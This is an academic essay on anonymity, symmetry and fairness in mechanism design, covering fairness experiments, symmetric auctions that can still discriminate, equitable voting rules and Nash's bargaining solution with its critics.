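Sugden and Wang tested how people react to biased rules in a card game where the highest card won. The fair rules let both players replace their cards equally often, and the unfair rules gave one player more replacements. The winner received nine lottery tickets and the loser three. The players then took turns to take tickets from each other, three at a time, destroying two of every three they took. They took more after the unfair game, and even the players whom the unfair rules had favoured did so.

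Chlaß (2026) disputes this reading in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, arguing that extra replacements either improve a player's chance of winning, in which case people may be reacting to unequal prospects, or do not, in which case they are not real opportunities. I find this a convincing objection to the claim that people care about symmetric rules for their own sake. Chlaß also objects that the taking stage gives the loser more options than the winner. But that stage also followed the fair card game, so the imbalance does not obviously explain why people took more after the unfair one.

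Lack of bias seems to be only part of what people want from a procedure. In Shor's (2009) *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, proposers decided whether the other person could refuse their offer. A purely selfish proposer would never allow refusal, but 33 of 54 online participants and 26 of 52 students did. Shor concludes that people value "voice", meaning a say in the decision. Anonymity does not guarantee voice, since a rule that gives nobody a say is also anonymous.

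Bouacida and Foucart (2025), in *Rituals of Reason*, asked people to choose how to allocate a reward to half of them. In their published data, 78% of a representative US sample preferred rock-paper-scissors to an open lottery, although both gave the same chance of success and were equally unpredictable. Some of the preference came from overconfidence, since 72.5% expected to win at rock-paper-scissors and only 56% expected to win the lottery. Even among those who expected to win the lottery but not the game, 63% chose the game. Both procedures are symmetric, so anonymity cannot account for the preference.

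### When the parties differ

*Parity Promotes Peace* reports an experiment in which offering a fair coin toss reduced conflict between two parties, and did so significantly more when they were more alike. This is consistent with the most serious objection to anonymity, that parties often differ in need, contribution or prior claim.

In Korpela's bankruptcy example, two claimants who invested very different amounts might both accept a division that discriminates between them, but such a division is hard to justify if they differ only in their preferences. Suppose a bankrupt firm has $60 left and owes Ann $90 and Bob $30. Both simply want more money, so their preferences are identical. An anonymous rule that depends only on preferences must therefore pay them equally. If it pays out everything, each gets $30, which is all that Bob is owed but a third of what Ann is owed.

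Anonymity can conflict with ownership. Suppose Ann owns a house that Bob also wants, and an anonymous rule decides who gets it based only on how much each of them wants it. If Bob gets the house and pays Ann $100,000 when he wants it more, then Ann must pay Bob $100,000 to keep her own house when their valuations are swapped. She would do better by staying out, so the rule is not individually rational.

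The natural reply is to let the rule take claims into account. Anonymity then requires that if Ann and Bob swapped both their claims and their preferences, their payments would swap too. In the bankruptcy, at least three rules meet this condition and pay out the full $60:

| Rule | Ann (owed $90) | Bob (owed $30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay in proportion to claims | $45 | $15 |
| Pay equal amounts, up to each claim | $30 | $30 |
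| Impose equal losses, down to zero | $60 | $0 |

*Fair allocation of disputed properties* (Ju and Moreno-Ternero, 2014) takes this approach to disputes over several goods at once. In its model, people have claims as well as preferences, and one part of the procedure turns the claims into individual rights. The fairness of the procedure can then be judged separately from the fairness of the final allocation.

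The reply works, but it weakens anonymity. As the table shows, the condition no longer helps to choose between three very different settlements. It also depends on which facts count as inputs to the rule. Suppose a rule gives the house to whoever holds a certain passport number. If passport numbers count as inputs, the rule is formally anonymous, since Bob would get the house if he held that passport, but nobody would call it impartial. To exclude it, we must first decide, on grounds other than anonymity, that passport numbers are irrelevant and debts are relevant.

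Another way to allow for differences is to require anonymity only within groups. Dönmez argues that students with different abilities, or patients with different conditions, may reasonably need different options, so he requires equal opportunity sets only among members of the same group. If each person forms their own group, this fairness requirement has no effect, which leaves ordinary Nash implementation.

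A large society can be divided into groups in many ways, but two people, such as Ann and Bob, can only be in the same group or in separate ones. If we put an owner and a non-owner, or a buyer and a seller, in different groups, anonymity within groups allows a rule to favour either of them without limit.

Anonymity still imposes a requirement if the rule refers to roles. "The seller sets the price" must then apply to Bob when he is the seller, just as it applies to Ann. This matters more to two dealers who buy from each other as often as they sell than to a landlord and tenant who will never trade places. A stricter test is to compare the roles themselves, using a relabelling like the one that matched Myerson's sellers with his buyers. A rule that passes this test cannot favour sellers as a group, but to apply it we must first decide which seller corresponds to which buyer.

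## Anonymous rules with discriminatory results, and fair rules that are not anonymous

A seller can favour Ann over Bob with a symmetric mechanism, simply by asking both of them who they are. Deb and Pai (2017), in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions*, describe this trick in a footnote. Each bidder sends a name along with a bid, and the seller announces rules such as these:

- If the names differ, the seller adds $20 to the bid that came with the name "Ann" before comparing the two. The higher total wins, and the winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won.
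- If both bidders give the same name, nobody gets the object and each pays a $100 fine.

Suppose the object is worth $50 to Ann and $60 to Bob. If both are honest, Ann's bid counts as $70, so she wins and pays $40. In an ordinary auction where the winner pays the loser's bid, Bob would win. He can't gain by posing as Ann, because both would then claim to be Ann and he would pay the fine. Neither gains by misstating a value, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. The mechanism is symmetric because swapping the two messages swaps the results.

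Strictly, the rules favour whoever says "Ann". If Ann expected Bob to say "Ann", she would do best to say "Bob", so the game has a second equilibrium in which Bob gets the bonus. The seller is relying on people to give their own names, which seems safe, but the rules do not guarantee it. Deb and Pai's own standard requires only that one equilibrium produce the intended result.

### When symmetry limits the designer

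Azrieli and Jain show that a symmetric mechanism can implement a social choice function if and only if one in which each person reports a name and a set of preferences can implement it. A designer can convert any symmetric mechanism with an equilibrium in which Ann and Bob follow different strategies into this form by having a computer send the message that the person named in each report would have sent with the reported preferences. The new mechanism is symmetric because the old one was. Lying about a name or a preference only produces a message that the liar could have sent before, so honesty is an equilibrium.

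Whether symmetry limits the designer therefore depends on what can happen when two people claim the same name. In the auction, a fine is enough to deter them. On Ann and Bob's plot, the designer can announce "Build whatever 'Ann' likes best, but leave the plot empty if the names match". Bob would rather have a workshop than an empty plot, so he gives his own name and Ann becomes a dictator.

Now suppose that they must build either a workshop or an orchard, that nobody can pay a fine, and that each knows what the other wants. When Ann wants the workshop and Bob wants the orchard, Ann can get her way only if she has a message that yields the workshop whatever Bob sends, since otherwise Bob would send a message that yields the orchard. In a symmetric mechanism, Bob can send Ann's message too. When their wishes are reversed, he can use it to force the workshop. Ann therefore cannot get her way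 in both cases, so symmetry does rule out discrimination here.

It stops doing so if Bob does not know which option Ann wants and thinks both equally likely. The designer can then toss a fair coin whenever the names match. Ann always gets her favourite. Bob gets his half the time whether or not he poses as Ann, so he has no reason to lie. This fits Azrieli and Jain's finding that symmetry is typically not very restrictive in Bayesian equilibrium, where people have private information.

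Under the stricter standard of dominant strategies, Azrieli and Jain find that symmetric mechanisms can implement only symmetric social choice functions. When each person has a single dominant message in a symmetric mechanism, the message that is best for Ann whatever Bob sends is also best for Bob if he has her preferences. So if the two swap preferences, they also swap messages, and therefore results. The name trick fails this standard because Bob would do better to call himself "Ann" if Ann called herself "Bob".

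Ties weaken the argument. Suppose Ann and Bob each decide whether a third party will pay the other $10. If they care only about their own money, neither has a reason to prefer either answer, so both answers are dominant. If Ann always says yes and Bob always says no, Bob collects $10 every time and Ann gets nothing.

### Ordinary-looking auctions that discriminate

Deb and Pai think a court challenge would easily defeat an auction that asked bidders to reveal their identities. They are mainly concerned with auctions that look ordinary. California's Proposition 209 and Michigan's Proposal 2 prohibit favoured treatment in government procurement on the basis of race, sex or ethnicity. Opponents have also successfully challenged auction designs that openly favour some groups, most prominently in the US Supreme Court case *Adarand Constructors v. Pena* (1995). The main response has been to suggest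 that public bodies use anonymous auctions, and Deb and Pai ask how much discrimination this requirement would prevent.

In their model, several buyers want one object. Each knows their own value for it, and everyone knows how likely the others' possible values are. The seller must run a symmetric auction, in which each buyer submits a single number, the highest bid above a minimum wins, and the same formula determines every buyer's payment from the bids. Losers as well as the winner may pay or receive money.

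One of their examples has two buyers, who can be Ann and Bob. Ann's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $2 to $4, and Bob's anywhere from $1 to $2. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, Ann would always win. A seller who wants the most revenue should sometimes let Bob win, because the risk of losing makes Ann pay more. Roger Myerson worked out the best way of doing this in 1981. The seller computes a "virtual value" for each buyer and sells to the one with the higher virtual value, provided it is positive. For a buyer with value *v*, the virtual value is

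*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*),

where *F*(*v*) is the probability that the buyer's value is below *v* and *f*(*v*) is the corresponding density. It comes to 2*v* − 4 for Ann and 2*v* − 2 for Bob. If the object is worth $2.50 to Ann and $1.80 to Bob, their virtual values are 1 and 1.6, so Bob wins. He wins a quarter of the time overall, and each time the object goes to the person who values it less. The seller earns about $2.17 on average, compared with $2 from a second-price auction with the best fixed minimum price.

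Myerson's procedure uses a different formula for each buyer, so it is openly discriminatory. Deb and Pai reproduce its results with a symmetric auction in which it is an equilibrium for each buyer to bid their own virtual value. Ann's bids then fall evenly between 0 and 4, and Bob's between 0 and 2. A buyer who bids *b*, where *b* is no more than 2, pays 5*b*/2 + *b*²/4 if the rival bids below 1, and receives *b*/2 if the rival bids 1 or more. Bids above 2, which only Ann makes, cost a flat $2.50. A bid of 1 works out like this:

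| | Rival bids below 1 | Rival bids 1 or more | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann bids 1 | Pays $2.75 (probability 1/2) | Receives $0.50 (probability 1/2) | About $1.13 |
| Bob bids 1 | Pays $2.75 (probability 1/4) | Receives $0.50 (probability 3/4) | About $0.31 |

The two rows differ only in the probabilities. Ann is bidding against Bob, who often bids low, while Bob is bidding against Ann, who usually bids high. The same bid therefore costs Ann more on average. She also wins more often with it, half the time compared with a quarter of the time for Bob, but she still pays more per win, $2.25 compared with his $1.25.

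The seller finds the formula by working backwards from the average payments that Myerson's auction requires. Let *l* be the payment when the rival bids low and *h* the payment when the rival bids high. For a bid of 1, they must satisfy

½*l* + ½*h* = 1.125 for Ann, and
¼*l* + ¾*h* = 0.3125 for Bob.

The only solution is *l* = 2.75 and *h* = −0.50. Two such equations always have a solution if Ann and Bob have different chances of bidding below the chosen threshold. In effect, the formula makes every buyer take a side bet on the rival's bid, and the bet is worse for Ann than for Bob. The formula doesn't name either buyer, but the seller had to know how each was likely to bid in order to write it.

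The method extends to any number of buyers and to many other goals. A seller can choose a separate scoring function for each buyer and sell to the buyer with the highest positive score. The only condition is that a buyer's score never falls when their value rises. Deb and Pai call this a hierarchical mechanism. Such mechanisms can sell to whoever values the object most, maximise revenue, or add a flat or percentage subsidy to the bids of a disadvantaged group. Deb and Pai prove that a symmetric auction can reproduce almost any of them, with the same winner in every case and the same average payments. McAfee and McMillan argued in 1989 that governments could cut procurement costs by openly discriminating among suppliers. If Deb and Pai are right, governments can, in theory, get the same savings without open discrimination.

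### The exception

The construction fails when two buyers have the same distribution of bids but need to pay different amounts for the same bid. This can happen only if the buyers' scores depend on statistical rank, which is the probability that a value drawn from a buyer's distribution would be lower than the buyer's actual value. Suppose Bob's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1 and Ann's anywhere from $1 to $2, and the seller adds $1 to Bob's bid to cancel Ann's advantage exactly. The object then goes to whichever of them has the higher rank.

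After the subsidy, Ann's and Bob's scores are spread evenly over the same range. Each faces the same odds, so a single formula must charge them the same average amount for the same bid. But for both buyers to bid honestly, Ann must pay $1 more than Bob whenever she wins. No symmetric auction can do this, and Deb and Pai show in an online appendix that choosing at random among several symmetric auctions does not help either. A symmetric auction can implement a subsidy of $0.99 or $1.50, so the seller can undercompensate or overcompensate Bob but can't compensate him exactly.

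Selection by rank also occurs outside auctions. The "Texas Top 10" programme guarantees admission to the University of Texas to any Texan student in the top tenth of their high school class. Texas adopted it after explicit race-based affirmative action was outlawed there. Because neighbourhoods are fairly segregated, the programme serves as a second-best substitute.

### Restrictions with more force

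If symmetry alone achieves so little, a regulator could also restrict the payment formula. Deb and Pai examine whether the seller could still maximise revenue under several simple restrictions. The answers below are for the first example, in which Ann's value lies between $2 and $4 and Bob's between $1 and $2.

| Additional requirement | Can the seller still maximise revenue? |
| --- | --- |
| A small change in a bid never causes a jump in payments | Yes |
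| Losers neither pay nor receive anything | No |
| A payment never falls when the rival bids more | No |
| A payment never falls when the bidder bids more | No |
| No bidder ever ends up worse off than by staying out | No |

The ban on charging or paying losers is less restrictive than this example suggests. Here, a bid of 2 beats only bids spread evenly between 0 and 2, whether Ann or Bob makes it. If only winners pay, Ann and Bob must therefore pay the same average price when they win with that bid, but maximising revenue requires $2.50 from Ann and $1.50 from Bob. Deb and Pai find that small adjustments to a mechanism nearly always avoid this problem.

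It is harder to evade the requirement that a bidder's payment never fall when the rival bids more. Ann tends to bid higher than Bob, so under a formula that meets this requirement, Bob would pay at least as much as she does for the same bid. The seller needs him to pay less than she does, and slightly adjusting the formula would not achieve that.

Protecting every bidder from a loss also prevents the discriminatory result. A bid of 1 might come from Bob, who values the object at $1.50, so the formula cannot charge more than $1.50 for that bid. Ann wins with that bid half the time, so she would pay at most $0.75 on average, less than the roughly $1.13 the seller needs from her. Bidders may impose this limit themselves by refusing to pay more than the object is worth to them.

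The symmetric version also depends on bidders knowing one another's distributions well enough to calculate their bids. Any first-price auction shares this weakness, but most real ones don't pay losing bidders. An auction with such odd payments would attract attention, so Deb and Pai's result is best read as a warning about what a symmetry requirement permits.

Knyazev's *Four Essays in Auction Theory and Contest Theory* (2018) also shows how a designer restricted to symmetric auctions can favour one bidder. Chen and Knyazev's *Optimal Discrimination-Free Auctions* (2025) applies the restriction to the social choice function as well as the rules, so that if Ann and Bob swapped values, they would swap results. It finds that the non-discriminating mechanism with the highest revenue is a second-price auction with a flexible reserve price, meaning a minimum price that depends on the losing bids.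 When the bidders' values come from different distributions, this auction earns strictly more than a second-price auction with any fixed reserve. A losing bid can help the seller guess how much the winner would pay, but the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

Ann's disadvantage in Deb and Pai's auction comes from the seller's detailed knowledge of each buyer, so another approach is to limit that knowledge. In *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, Tang and Wang (2026) study a seller who knows only the distribution of one anonymous statistic, such as the highest or second-highest value, and wants the best revenue guarantee across all cases consistent with that distribution. Such a seller gains nothing by discriminating. If a mechanism favours Ann, the seller could toss a coin to decide which buyer gets her role without lowering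 the guarantee, because the seller's information doesn't distinguish the buyers.

Simple auctions do well for a seller who plans for the worst case. If the seller knows the distribution of the highest value, posting a single price gives the best guarantee. If the seller knows the distribution of the second-highest value, a second-price auction with a suitable reserve price achieves at least about 59% of the best guarantee, and the full guarantee under a further condition. A seller willing to guess which buyer is richer might still want to discriminate.

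### Equal roles without anonymity

A rule can also give everyone the same role without being anonymous. Bartholdi and colleagues call such rules equitable. In one of their examples, a university has 100 academics in ten departments of ten. Each academic also sits on one of ten university-wide committees, and each committee has one member from every department. If a whole department and a whole committee all vote the same way, their choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides.

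A bloc made up of one department and one committee has 19 members, who can outvote the other 81 people. Two blocs can never win for opposite sides, because every department shares one member with every committee. The rule is not anonymous, since the result may change if a member of the bloc swaps votes with an opponent outside it. But everyone belongs to one department and one committee, and all the departments and all the committees are interchangeable, so no one has a special role.

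Bartholdi and colleagues prove that for any number *n* of voters, some equitable rule has a winning bloc of about 2√*n* people, and no equitable rule has one smaller than √*n*. The lower bound is easiest to see if the voters sit in a circle and moving everyone round by the same number of seats never changes the result. If *S* is a winning bloc, the people *k* seats further round also form one. Two winning blocs must overlap, because otherwise they could vote for opposite sides and both win. So for each of the *n* possible values of *k*, some two members of *S* (or one member counted twice, when *k* is zero) must sit exactly *k* seats apart. *S* has only |*S*|² ordered pairs, so |*S*|² ≥ *n*. For 140 million voters, the lower bound is nearly 12,000 people.

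Whether such a rule is fair depends on who fills the seats. Voters don't care how seats are assigned under an anonymous rule, while under an equitable rule they need not care which seat they get but have good reason to care who sits with whom. An organiser who knows how people will vote could group 19 allies into one department and one committee. Bartholdi and colleagues recognise that rules based on counties are open to gerrymandering, and treat manipulation as a separate issue from equity. I think this is a large concession, since many people dislike gerrymandering because it makes some votes count for less than others.

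Stronger versions of equity require that any ordered group of *k* voters can take the place of any other such group. Ordinary equity is the case *k* = 1, and anonymity is the case *k* = *n*. With *k* = 2, majority rule is the only neutral and positively responsive rule for almost every size of electorate, and with *k* = 6 it is the only one for every size. In a large electorate, May's theorem therefore holds under a much weaker condition than anonymity.

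### Why two people gain nothing

Equity can also help a group avoid ties. According to Bartholdi and colleagues, Isbell showed in 1960 that for some even numbers of voters, but not others, an equitable and neutral rule can avoid ties entirely when everyone has a strict preference. Majority rule can tie with any even number of voters, because they may split evenly.

An icosahedron, the regular solid with twenty triangular faces, can be used to build a fair rule for six voters that is not anonymous. Its twelve corners form six opposite pairs, and each voter is assigned one pair. The corners of each face belong to three different voters, and opposite faces give the same three, so there are ten trios. The majority wins unless the voters split three against three, in which case exactly one side is one of these trios, and that side wins. The six voters have the same role because the solid looks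 the same from every corner, but the rule is not anonymous because swapping the votes of two voters on opposite sides of a tie can change which side wins.

With only two voters, an equitable rule is also anonymous, because the only way to put Ann in Bob's place is to swap them. If the rule is also neutral, it must declare a tie whenever they disagree.

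## Symmetry in Nash's bargaining problem

Ann and Bob have no compromise available when one wants a workshop and the other wants an orchard. If they can toss a coin or divide some money, however, a procedure can be both anonymous and efficient. Nash's 1950 paper is still the standard treatment of such cases. It derives a single bargaining solution from a few conditions, including symmetry.

### Four conditions and a product

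Nash starts from the set *S* of utility pairs that two people can reach by agreement. *S* is convex because they can agree to lotteries, and each person gets utility 0 if they disagree. He assumes that *S* is closed and bounded, and that some agreement would benefit both people. A bargaining solution picks one point from every such set, so it is a social choice rule that depends only on utilities.

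Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, lists the conditions as follows:

- Efficiency: the solution is a Pareto efficient point of *S*.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number multiplies that person's utility at the solution by the same number and changes nothing else.
- Symmetry: if *S* contains (*b*, *a*) whenever it contains (*a*, *b*), both people get the same utility.
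- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the old solution is still available, it remains the solution.

Only one solution meets all four conditions. Among the points where neither person does worse than by disagreeing, it picks the one with the largest product *u*₁*u*₂.

For the vacant plot, the product is 20 for the workshop or the orchard, 25 for the garage and 36 for the coin toss, so Ann and Bob should toss the coin. Nash remarked that a fair bargain might use chance to decide who benefits. If two people want the same indivisible object and have nothing else to trade, his solution is always a fair coin toss. This holds however much each of them wants the object, because the frontier is a straight line and rescaling their utilities makes it symmetric.

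In Nash's full version of the barter between Bill and Jack, the two have nine objects between them. In the solution, Bill gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, a larger total but a product of only 56. If the numbers are dollar values and the two can also exchange money, Bill should instead keep the ball and pay Jack $5, so that each gains $9. Nash points out that his solution gives the two equal money profits when money measures utility for both.

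Nash's symmetry condition is weaker than anonymity because it applies only when the problem itself is symmetric. Suppose a rule chooses equal utilities whenever some choice of scales makes *S* symmetric, with utilities measured on those scales, and otherwise gives Ann the best result she can get without leaving Bob worse off than he would be under disagreement. This rule is efficient, scale invariant and symmetric, but not anonymous. If a rule must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, only the product rule remains, and it is anonymous because multiplying two utilities gives the same result in either order.

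### How the proof uses symmetry

The proof starts from the point of *S* with the largest product. Choose the two scales so that this point becomes (1, 1). No point of *S* can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose that (1 + *p*, 1 + *q*) did, so that *p* + *q* is positive. Since *S* is convex, it also contains the points on the line from (1, 1) to that point. A fraction *t* of the way along, the product is

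(1 + *tp*)(1 + *tq*) = 1 + *t*(*p* + *q*) + *t*²*pq*,

which exceeds 1 when *t* is small enough. But 1 is the largest product in *S*, so there is no such point, and the whole of *S* lies on or below the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2.

We can draw a large square that contains *S*, has one side on that line and is symmetric between the two people. In this larger problem, symmetry requires equal utilities, and efficiency then leaves only (1, 1). Since (1, 1) also belongs to *S*, independence makes it the solution of *S*, and scale invariance then gives the solution in the original scales.

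The proof uses symmetry only once, for a problem in which two people divide a fixed total. The other conditions extend the solution of that problem to every other problem.

The argument also relies on convexity. If Ann and Bob could choose only the workshop, the orchard or the empty plot, with no lottery, the set would be symmetric, but only the empty plot would give them equal utilities, so symmetry would conflict with efficiency. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) concludes that symmetry needs weakening once the theory covers non-convex sets. One way is to let a solution contain several points. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) requires only that if the solution of a symmetric problem contains a point, it also contains the mirror image. The product rule satisfies this by selecting both the workshop and the orchard, but Ann and Bob must still choose between them.

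### Three ways to divide $100

Suppose Ann and Bob can share $100 if they agree on a division, and get nothing otherwise. Ann's utility is the number of dollars she gets, *x*, and Bob's is the square root of his share, √(100 − *x*). Bob is therefore more cautious than Ann. He likes an even chance of $100 or nothing as much as $25 for certain, while Ann likes it as much as $50 for certain.

Nash's solution maximises *x*√(100 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(100 − *x*) = *x*, so Ann gets $66.67.

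Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derive a different solution from four axioms of their own. Each person gets the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Ann could get at most 100, and Bob's utility could be at most 10, so the condition is

*x*/100 = √(100 − *x*)/10.

The common fraction is about 0.618, which gives Ann $61.80. A third rule simply divides the money equally.

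| Rule | Ann's money | Bob's money | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | $66.67 | $33.33 | 66.67 | 5.77 | 384.9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $61.80 | $38.20 | 61.80 | 6.18 | 382.0 |
| Equal money | $50.00 | $50.00 | 50.00 | 7.07 | 353.6 |

All three divisions are efficient, and all three rules are anonymous, because Ann and Bob would swap shares if they swapped utility functions. (However, Vartiainen (2011) proves in *Mechanism Design view to the Nash Program* that no mechanism can implement either of the first two rules in Nash equilibrium for all increasing utility functions.) Tossing a coin for the whole $100 is also anonymous, but it gives Ann an expected utility of 50 and Bob 5, and both would prefer the Nash division. Requiring both anonymity and efficiency therefore rules out some procedures but still leaves many to choose from.

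The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a regulation caps Bob's share at $50. His Nash share stays at $33.33, which is still available. His Kalai–Smorodinsky share falls from $38.20 to $26.80, because that solution depends on the most he could get, which is now lower. It seems odd that Bob should lose money because of a cap that was above his original share.

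*Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) illustrates an oddity of Nash's solution, which is that adding options can hurt one of the parties. Suppose Ann and Bob can have utilities of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or use lotteries between these. Nash's solution gives them 75 each. If (100, 70) becomes available, Nash's solution moves there, because the product of their utilities is 7,000 instead of 5,625, and Bob loses 5. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace Nash's independence condition with a monotonicity condition, under which new options should leave nobody worse off if neither person's best possible result changes. In this example, their solution raises both people's utilities from 75 to about 76.9, using a lottery between (0, 100) and the new option.

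The table also shows Nash's solution giving the cautious party the smaller share. If Bob is cautious because he is poor, an arbitrator who follows Nash will give more money to the richer person. Nalebuff faced a similar argument when his company was negotiating with one 2,000 times its size over how to split $5 million of savings. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that money meant less to it, so it needed more to get an equal benefit. Nalebuff's side replied that a company that cared so little about money could easily give up $4 million.

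Both arguments rely on symmetry, one between gains and the other between sacrifices. Nalebuff shows that the choice matters even when money plays no part. Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli, and Abe wants only two thirds of it. Nash's solution gives each half. Applying the same four conditions to what each person gives up from the most they could have had gives Abe a third and Bea two thirds. Nalebuff reports that the experimental evidence is mixed, with one study of bargaining over tokens closer to equal sacrifices and another closer to equal gains.

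### Dropping symmetry

Nalebuff credits Ehud Kalai (1977) with extending Nash's result to the case without symmetry. The extension follows the same proof. Suppose that when Ann and Bob divide a total utility of 1, the solution gives Ann *w* and Bob 1 − *w*, with both shares positive. In any other problem, find the point that maximises

*u*₁^*w* × *u*₂^(1 − *w*)

and choose the scales so that this point becomes (*w*, 1 − *w*). The rest of *S* then lies on or below the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 1, and independence makes that point the solution. Economists call this a weighted Nash solution. Efficiency, scale invariance, independence and the requirement that both people gain therefore determine everything except the number *w*, and symmetry sets it at ½.

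In the $100 problem, a weighted solution gives Ann 2*w*/(1 + *w*) of the money:

| Ann's weight *w* | Ann's money | Bob's money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | $40.00 | $60.00 |
| 1/3 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1/2 | $66.67 | $33.33 |
| 3/4 | $85.71 | $14.29 |

Every row is efficient, so imposing symmetry on these two bargainers wastes nothing. The second row gives the same split as an equal division of money here, but the two rules are different. If Ann and Bob traded utility functions while Ann kept her weight of a third, she would get $20 and Bob $80.

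### Equal skill or equal concern

Nash defended symmetry as a description of two bargainers with equal skill. On this reading, the condition helps predict what highly rational people who know each other's tastes would agree on. It fails if Ann is the better negotiator, and the natural prediction would then be a weighted solution with *w* above ½.

Symmetry needs a different defence when an arbitrator chooses the outcome. The Kellogg School of Management restates the axioms as questions about what an arbitrator should do, including whether to "choose symmetrically when the original problem is symmetric". An arbitrator who says yes is promising impartiality, which doesn't depend on how well the parties haggle. But another of the questions is whether the arbitrator should consider only the alternatives, the parties' preferences and their options if talks fail. Anyone who thinks Ann's past work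 on the plot should count will say no.

Deciding from utilities alone can also make different problems look the same. de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, gives five examples that share one set of utility pairs. In the first, two people who care only about their average winnings divide up to $4, and it is reasonable to expect $2 each. In the second, one such person can get as much as $16 and the other at most $4. Dividing the utilities of the person who can get $16 by 4 makes the problem symmetric in Nash's sense, and his solution is a fair coin toss between $16 for that person and $4 for the other, for average winnings of $8 and $2. De Clippel does not argue that such results are wrong, but he thinks nobody should accept as an axiom that such different problems must have matching solutions.

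Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) reprinted a 1959 essay that urged game theorists to abandon symmetry. In part of his argument, two people have until midnight to divide $100, with identical opportunities to make and refuse offers. At some last moment before midnight, both can still change their offers, so each has to make a final offer without seeing the other's. Either can force the game to that point by refusing every earlier offer, so the earlier negotiation may achieve nothing. Schelling compares this to a race for a $100 prize among people who all run equally fast and know it, and who have no reason to run because every race ends in a tie.

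Real bargainers can often break the tie. Schelling adds a turnstile through which a player can leave but not return, while their offer still stands. Whoever leaves first wins, because the other player must then accept the offer or get nothing. Even if a coin toss decides who starts nearer the turnstile, the result is lopsided. Schelling accepts that the players' average results are still symmetric, but says that an analyst who looks only at averages learns very little about how people play.

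Schelling also denies that rationality requires equal treatment. John Harsanyi had defended symmetry by arguing that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to concede more than he would concede himself in a similar position. Schelling imagines two people who divide $100 into $80 and $20, each expecting this division and knowing that the other expects it too. The one who gets $20 makes no mistake, since holding out for $50 would leave him with nothing. A sign on a blackboard could have given them the idea, and that would be reason enough to follow it if each expected the other to do so. We could call these people irrational only by making symmetry part of the definition of rationality.

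According to Schelling, bargainers need a clue to help them settle on the same division. Two people can divide $100 to the nearest cent in 9,999 ways that leave both with something. Equality is one possible clue, often a prominent one, but how often people follow it is an empirical question. Schelling suspects that game theorists find Nash's solution attractive for a similar reason, because it picks out a unique point when the players have only the mathematics to guide them.

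Schelling's argument is a strong objection to symmetry as a law of rational behaviour. It is a weaker objection to symmetry as a rule for arbitrators, because an arbitrator would have to explain to the person with $20 why the blackboard should matter.

Contractarian philosophers cannot justify symmetry as easily as an arbitrator can. They try to derive justice from what rational, self-interested people would agree to, so they can't assume impartiality at the outset. Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint that rationality does not imply, and that this problem is fatal both to the philosopher David Gauthier's theory and to theories that use Nash's solution.

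A contractarian could reply that the theory concerns what people would agree to purely because they are rational, so the description should leave out turnstiles and blackboards. If the remaining facts determine a single agreement and are the same for both people, the agreement must treat them alike. This argument is valid and has no moral premises, but its weak point is the assumption that the facts determine a single agreement. If rational people could settle on $80 and $20 as well as on $50 each, rationality alone does not select either division. The contractarian would also need a reason for leaving out the turnstile that would satisfy the person standing next to it.

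### With rankings alone

Nash's solution depends on more than how people rank sums of money. Bob prefers more money to less whether his utility is the number of dollars or its square root, but Nash's solution gives him $50 in the first case and $33.33 in the second. Economists call a solution ordinal if it selects the same agreement when we replace anyone's utility with an increasing function of it. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) notes that neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's is ordinal.

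For two people, no efficient and anonymous solution that looks only at utilities can pass it. Suppose Ann and Bob divide one dollar and the utilities are their shares, *x* and 1 − *x*. Now replace Ann's utility *u* by *u*², and Bob's utility *v* by 2*v* − *v*². Both functions rise from 0 to 1 as the share rises from 0 to 1, so the rankings and the disagreement point stay the same. The division with utilities (*x*, 1 − *x*) now has utilities

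(*x*², 1 − *x*²).

These also add up to 1, so the set of possible utility pairs is exactly what it was before.

A solution that depends only on this set must choose the same utility pair before and after the change, and an ordinal solution must also choose the same division of the dollar. The equal division can't meet both conditions, because its utilities change from (½, ½) to (¼, ¾). The utilities of every other division that gives something to each person change too, and only the two extremes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), stay the same. An efficient solution that meets both conditions must therefore give the whole dollar to one person. But the set is symmetric, so an anonymous solution that gives everything to Ann must also give everything to Bob, which is impossible.

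*The Impossibility of Anonymous Ordinal Solutions for two Person Bargaining Problems* (Lahiri, 1989) proves the general result. De Clippel cites an earlier version by Lloyd Shapley (1969), which requires that both people gain from the agreement instead of requiring anonymity. With neither requirement, giving Ann everything is an efficient ordinal solution.

The result depends on there being only two people. When Ann and Bob divide a dollar, each level of Ann's utility goes with exactly one level of Bob's, so a change in his scale can always compensate for a change in hers. When three people divide a dollar, a change in the third person's scale usually cannot compensate for changes in the other two. If the three utilities add up to 1, any change of scale changes the set. Shapley later found an ordinal solution for three people, according to *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point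 Property*.

The theorem also does not rule out ordinal solutions for two people if the rule can use information other than utilities. For example, dividing the dollar equally is efficient and anonymous, and it requires knowing only that both people want more money. This does not contradict the theorem because the rule depends on how many cents each person gets, which the set of utility pairs doesn't show.

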